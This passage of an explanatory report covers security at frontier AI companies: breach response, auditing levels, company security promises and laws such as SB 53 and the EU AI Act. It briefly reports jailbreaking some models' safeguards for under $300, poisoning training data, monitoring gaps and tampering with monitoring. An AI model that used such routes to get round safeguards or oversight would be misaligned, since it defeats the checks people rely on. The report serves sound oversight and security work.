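An intruder who could change files may have left changes behind. Cursor checked every other extension in its marketplace and rebuilt the store. An AI company would need to compare its weights, training data, safety tests and monitoring code with copies it knows are clean. Until then, it shouldn't rely on test results from when the intruder had access.

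The company can then work out what the thief can do. Suppose its logs show that 40 gigabytes left a server holding the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. That is too little for a complete copy of the full file or the 144-gigabyte compressed version. Only the most heavily compressed version, which nobody has shown to work, would fit. But if the logs cover only the past 30 days and the intruder had access for 90, the company can't rule out that the whole model was stolen.

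People at risk need a warning they can act on. Cursor emailed affected customers a list of the keys to replace and asked the services that issued those keys to cancel them. It also published instructions for checking whether a computer had received the malicious extension. A company that is still investigating can say what it has checked, what it hasn't, and when it will next report. Waiting for certainty would spare some people a false alarm, but a lot can happen in a day, as it did in Uber's case.

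Other potential victims also need to know about a breach. Halborn's *Explained* (2026), a security company's account of the Mercor breach, points out that some organisations hit through LiteLLM may not have realised it. A company can help others check their systems by describing how the attackers got in, and it can usually do this without revealing what it lost.

Fireworks reported its breaches to law enforcement and hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks to investigate. Authorities can sometimes seize an attacker's servers or connect one company's breach with another's. Bengio and colleagues note that governments also hold classified information about foreign hackers that AI companies can't see. An odd login that means little to a company might match an operation that an intelligence agency is already following.

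The final step is to review why the breach happened. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the Claude Code leak came from a manual step in the release process that "should have been better automated" and that such mistakes are never one person's fault, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Not blaming individuals makes prompt reports more likely. A delay would have been harmful here because people were copying the files within hours.

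But a review has to lead to changes. Anthropic had exposed Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025, 13 months earlier. A simple automatic check could block the release of any package that contains a source map. Whoever leads the review should have the authority to order this check and should test some months later that it works.

### How the response depends on what escaped

| | Weights | An insight | Customer data |
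|---|---|---|---|
| What to find out first | Whether enough left to make a working copy | Who learned it, and whether they could have guessed it anyway | Whose data it was, and whether it included passwords |
| What the company can still undo | It can get some public copies removed, but not private ones | Very little, though a court may restrict what a particular person does | It can cancel passwords and keys, but can't make personal facts private again |
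| Whom to warn first | The government, and organisations that defend against what the model can do | Managers and lawyers, and safety staff if it concerns safeguards | The customers, and anyone else the data describes |
| What to change afterwards | Safety claims that assumed nobody else had the model | Plans that assumed a lead over rivals | How much data the company keeps and shares |

If stolen weights appear online, the company should still ask websites to remove them. Bengio and colleagues say removal is a significant barrier for casual users, though determined ones will find another copy. If the thief keeps the model private, there is nothing for websites to remove, and the company may not know who has it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, includes another country stealing a powerful model among its scenarios.

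If a model's weights are stolen, the company should tell the government what the model can do, including test results it had kept secret. Defenders need those results more once an attacker has the model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company could also give more defenders access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos through Project Glasswing. The company should also correct any published safety assessment that relied on filters or account bans.

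It is less clear whether the company should announce the theft immediately. An announcement lets everyone prepare, but other criminals would also learn that a copy exists, and the thief might realize that investigators are close. A short delay agreed with the government seems reasonable if the thief is keeping the model private, but not if it is already circulating. The company may also feel pressure to train its next model faster to regain its lead. If it cuts safety testing to do so, that model will be more dangerous too.

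A company may never learn whether anyone used a stolen insight. A rival whose models suddenly improve might have stolen the method or discovered it independently. If the company can identify the person who took the insight, it can go to court, as xAI did with its former engineer. Otherwise, it can do little except revise its plans.

Some insights also help attackers interfere with a company's work. Halborn warns that someone who knows how OpenAI collects training data could more easily poison that data. A company whose collection methods leak should therefore check its incoming data more carefully. If a safeguard's design leaks, the company should assume that attackers will study it, and fix any weakness that secrecy had been hiding. It could then share the design with independent researchers, since withholding it would no longer do much to stop attackers.

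Customers can protect themselves after a breach only if they know about it. Someone whose password was in a stolen conversation can change it, and a business whose unpublished plans were exposed can prepare for them to become public. To warn them, the company needs to know whose conversations it holds. Cursor said it had identified and contacted every user whose coding sessions were exposed. Arghire reports that most of the stolen Notion transcripts couldn't be attributed to anyone. That anonymity gives the people who wrote them some privacy, but could also make it impossible to warn them.

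## Judging whether a company's security is adequate

A breach reveals a lot about a company's security, but only after the information has been taken. A board member, a regulator or someone with a job offer has to judge that security earlier, mostly from the company's own claims. They also need to know which model the company is protecting and from whom. Security that would stop a criminal gang from stealing an average model may be far too weak to protect one that a state badly wants.

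### Ranking the evidence

General promises are the weakest evidence, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "take security seriously". It is easier to show publicly that a company broke a promise to protect against a particular attacker by a particular date. Statements to investors deserve a little more trust, because companies can be sued for misleading them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus says these safeguards delayed the main training of a new model by more than a month. That was a specific and expensive step, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were good enough afterwards. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its models could develop too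 quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

A published list of controls is better, because a specialist can see what is missing from it. But a listed control may not be running everywhere. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons requests in May 2025, but they didn't run on its contractors' conversations with its models for the next eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). These filters guard against misuse, not theft, but any control can have the same kind of gap.

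ai.rud.is (2026), a security commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, points out a gap in the company's after-the-fact monitoring, which didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this monitoring to most, but not all, other internal use of its frontier models as agents. Anthropic disclosed these gaps itself, but other companies may have similar ones that they haven't looked for.

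The two most common security certificates are ISO 27001, for which an outside auditor checks that a company has a working system for managing security risks, and SOC 2, an accountant's report on the company's controls. A "Type I" SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a "Type II" report also covers how well they worked over several months. Both certificates can catch ordinary lapses, such as accounts that nobody closed. But the company largely chooses which systems the auditor examines, and neither standard requires the auditor to test whether a foreign intelligence agency could copy a frontier model.

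A security certificate might cover the product that customers use but leave out the research systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a boundary mismatch. A thief could steal the model's weights through the weaker research systems.

Attack exercises give stronger evidence, but mostly when the attackers succeed. A team with an even chance of breaking in on each attempt will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Anyone judging the results also needs to know how skilled the attackers were, how long they had, what access they started with and what was off limits.

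Anthropic gave some of these details in October 2026 about a test of its biological weapons filters. It compared an automated attacker with outsiders who had competed for rewards, using eight questions and three generations of filters. Anthropic says the automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt on every question against every generation, and took one or two days, while the competitions had taken weeks or months. A company could publish the same kind of detail about attempts to steal its weights without revealing flaws it hasn't fixed.

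Independent auditors can combine tests with documents and interviews, and can judge a company's conclusion separately from its argument. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared later.

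Known breaches are the best evidence that a company's security is inadequate, but a clean record is rather weak evidence that it is adequate, since a theft may never be discovered. It also matters who discovered each incident. OpenAI's staff found the recorder in the conference room, but a reporter found Anthropic's unpublished files and an outside researcher spotted the Claude Code leak. If outsiders find most of a company's incidents, the company is probably missing others. A company may also report more incidents than its rivals because it looks harder for them.

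### A proposal for auditing frontier companies

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors use confidential information to check frontier AI companies' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main public model is well protected, even though an internal model with wider permissions runs on less secure machines. A finding can also go out of date within days if someone changes a setting.

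They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how confident an auditor can be. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor uses | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system, a few internal documents, the company's own statements | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
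| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal records, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or employee, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, physical tests of chips | Entirely new ways to cheat |

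Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI's embedded assessments have some features of AAL-2, including interviews and internal records, but each covers a much narrower subject than the company's security.

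The levels measure how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, and an auditor could be highly confident that a company's security is poor. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for how it works, so a favourable report is little evidence that the weights are safe from theft. To find out whether they are, a board needs an audit at AAL-2 or higher, with security specialists on the team.

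Financial auditors missed enormous frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors earning most of their money from a few large clients. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Anthropic, for example, added goals for physical and platform security in October 2026 because it was building more of its own data centres. An audit from before that expansion would provide little information about the new buildings.

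Some contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more auditing work if companies adopted it. That is a reason for someone to check the auditors too, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The proposal includes a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What five companies have promised

Companies revise their policies often, so the date of a promise matters. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The table gives the date of each policy it describes.

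| Company | Main security promise | Attackers left out | Conditions, changes and missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Sophisticated insiders; states that target Anthropic in particular | In February 2026 it dropped a promise to hold back insufficiently protected models whatever its rivals did |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Adequate safeguards before it releases a "High" capability model, and during development if the capability is "Critical" | No class of attacker named | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
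| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks | States, at that level | In February 2025 it said that following its framework might depend on other developers doing the same |
| Meta (February 2025) | Few people with access to its most dangerous models, and protection against theft | No class of attacker named | At the highest risk level, protection only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
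| xAI (August 2025) | Security sufficient to stop a motivated thief who isn't a state | States | It published the final policy about three months after its own deadline |

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect even against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, but its own ASL-3 standard does not cover such insiders.

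Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, but the company also judges that argument. The policy does contain some checks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial stake in the company, must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with its competitors'. Anthropic must also get an outside review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important evidence.

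About once a year, Anthropic will also commission an outside check on whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The check won't cover results, so a company could pass it by writing every required report on time, even if the reports described weak security.

Deadlines have slipped too. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests. In May 2026, it moved the deadline for studying isolated networks from that month to September because it wanted the staff to work on general security first. Both decisions may have been sensible, but when a company responds to a missed deadline by setting a longer one, its board should ask what would have made it stop work instead.

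Outside ratings from 2026 don't show which company is hardest to steal from. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies (Krishan, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F (TIC's en la Web, *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+*, 2026). These overall grades cover six areas of safety, so a company could raise its grade without protecting its weights any better.

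FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports only how much it costs to make a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but the testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. These results are useful evidence about misuse, but a model that refuses every harmful request may still be stored on a badly protected server.

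### The legal minimum

Three laws set a minimum for large developers, and none of them names a RAND security level.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main threshold | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | More than 10²⁶ calculations, and over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Similar to SB 53 |
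| Security duty | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, and follow it | Similar to SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

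The EU's Code of Practice offers one possible standard for adequate security. A company that follows the code's security chapter has to state which attackers it plans to stop, and these must include insiders as well as outsiders who aren't working for a state. It also has to track every copy of its unreleased weights, encrypt them, limit who can reach them, and have outsiders test its defences. If someone steals the weights, it has to make a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. A company doesn't need these protections for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

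The code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) credit the code with requiring extensive cybersecurity measures, but worry that the EU relies too much on companies to regulate themselves and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise that enforcement requires.

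SB 53 makes a company's published security practices enforceable, but it lets the company decide how strong they are. A company can comply by promising little, and it can weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty to report incidents has an even larger gap, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a state copied a model and kept it quiet, the company would probably not have to report the theft. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal legislation would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as an incident (Anthropic, 2026).

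The fines differ greatly. California can fine Anthropic at most $1 million for one violation. The company takes in that much about every 12 minutes, based on EconoTimes's figure of $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be about $1 billion. In California, bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry a large company more than the fine does.

### Who should pay for security

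Suppose stronger security would delay a model at a cost of $500 million, and would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The figures are invented, but they show the problem:

- Expected saving for the company: 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million
- Expected saving for everyone: 0.1 × $22 billion = $2.2 billion

The delay is well worth it for society, but it loses the company money, so a company that cared only about profit would skip it. A company that delays for the public's benefit has to accept a loss that its rivals may avoid.

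**Leaving it to companies** has some advantages. They know their own systems, can change a defence in a day, and already have a strong reason to protect something so expensive. Anthropic's delay of more than a month shows that a company will sometimes accept a real setback voluntarily. But Anthropic also says it can't follow its own industry-wide recommendations alone. In its policy, it promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay development until it has a strong safety argument. Delay would hurt it least in that situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI.

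Mandatory standards would put the same burden on every domestic company at once, so a careful one wouldn't fall behind its domestic rivals. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. The objections are that foreign companies may ignore the rules, that a fixed list of controls soon goes out of date, and that companies may learn to satisfy the list without becoming safer. A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring a result, such as withstanding an approved team of attackers for three months, and letting companies choose their methods.

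**Government help** makes the most sense against attacks by states, because intelligence agencies can watch state operations and companies mostly can't. But taxpayers would be helping very rich companies, and a government that protects a model may expect a say in how the company uses it. Secrecy is another problem, because the public can't judge whether a company passed a test without knowing what the test required. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models.

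Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors assess AI companies under government supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and that a single institution shouldn't hold all the power to oversee AI.

The strongest case is for dividing the work between companies and governments. Companies can afford ordinary protection and should pay for it, with a legal minimum and regular audits so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. Governments can warn companies about foreign operations and provide teams that test their defenses with realistic attacks. Companies should have to meet the legal minimum before they get this help. Otherwise a company could neglect cheap measures, such as removing old accounts, and rely on public help for everything else.

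### Questions to ask

A board member can demand exact answers to these questions, and a regulator often can. A job applicant will get fewer details, but can still find out whether anyone at the company knows the answers. Withholding a number may be good security, but it is a bad sign if nobody has counted. Anthropic, for instance, shares its complete security roadmap with all full-time staff, so an applicant there can at least ask whether employees have read and believe it.

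| Question | What a poor answer sounds like |
|---|---|
| Which attackers should your defences stop, and which have you decided not to plan for? | "Our security is industry-leading." |
| How many copies of the weights exist, and who could copy one without a second person's approval? | "Only people who need access have it." |
| What did your last attack team manage to reach, and what remains unfixed? | "They found nothing serious", with no word on how long they had or what was off limits |
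| Which staff, contractors and systems does your monitoring not cover? | "We monitor everything." |
| Who discovered your last three security incidents? | "We haven't had any." |
| When did security last delay a launch or a training run? | "Security never slows us down." |
| Which security promise did you last weaken or miss, and who approved that? | "Our policy is a living document." |
| Which outsider has seen the full evidence, and can they publish their disagreement? | "We have all the usual certificates." |
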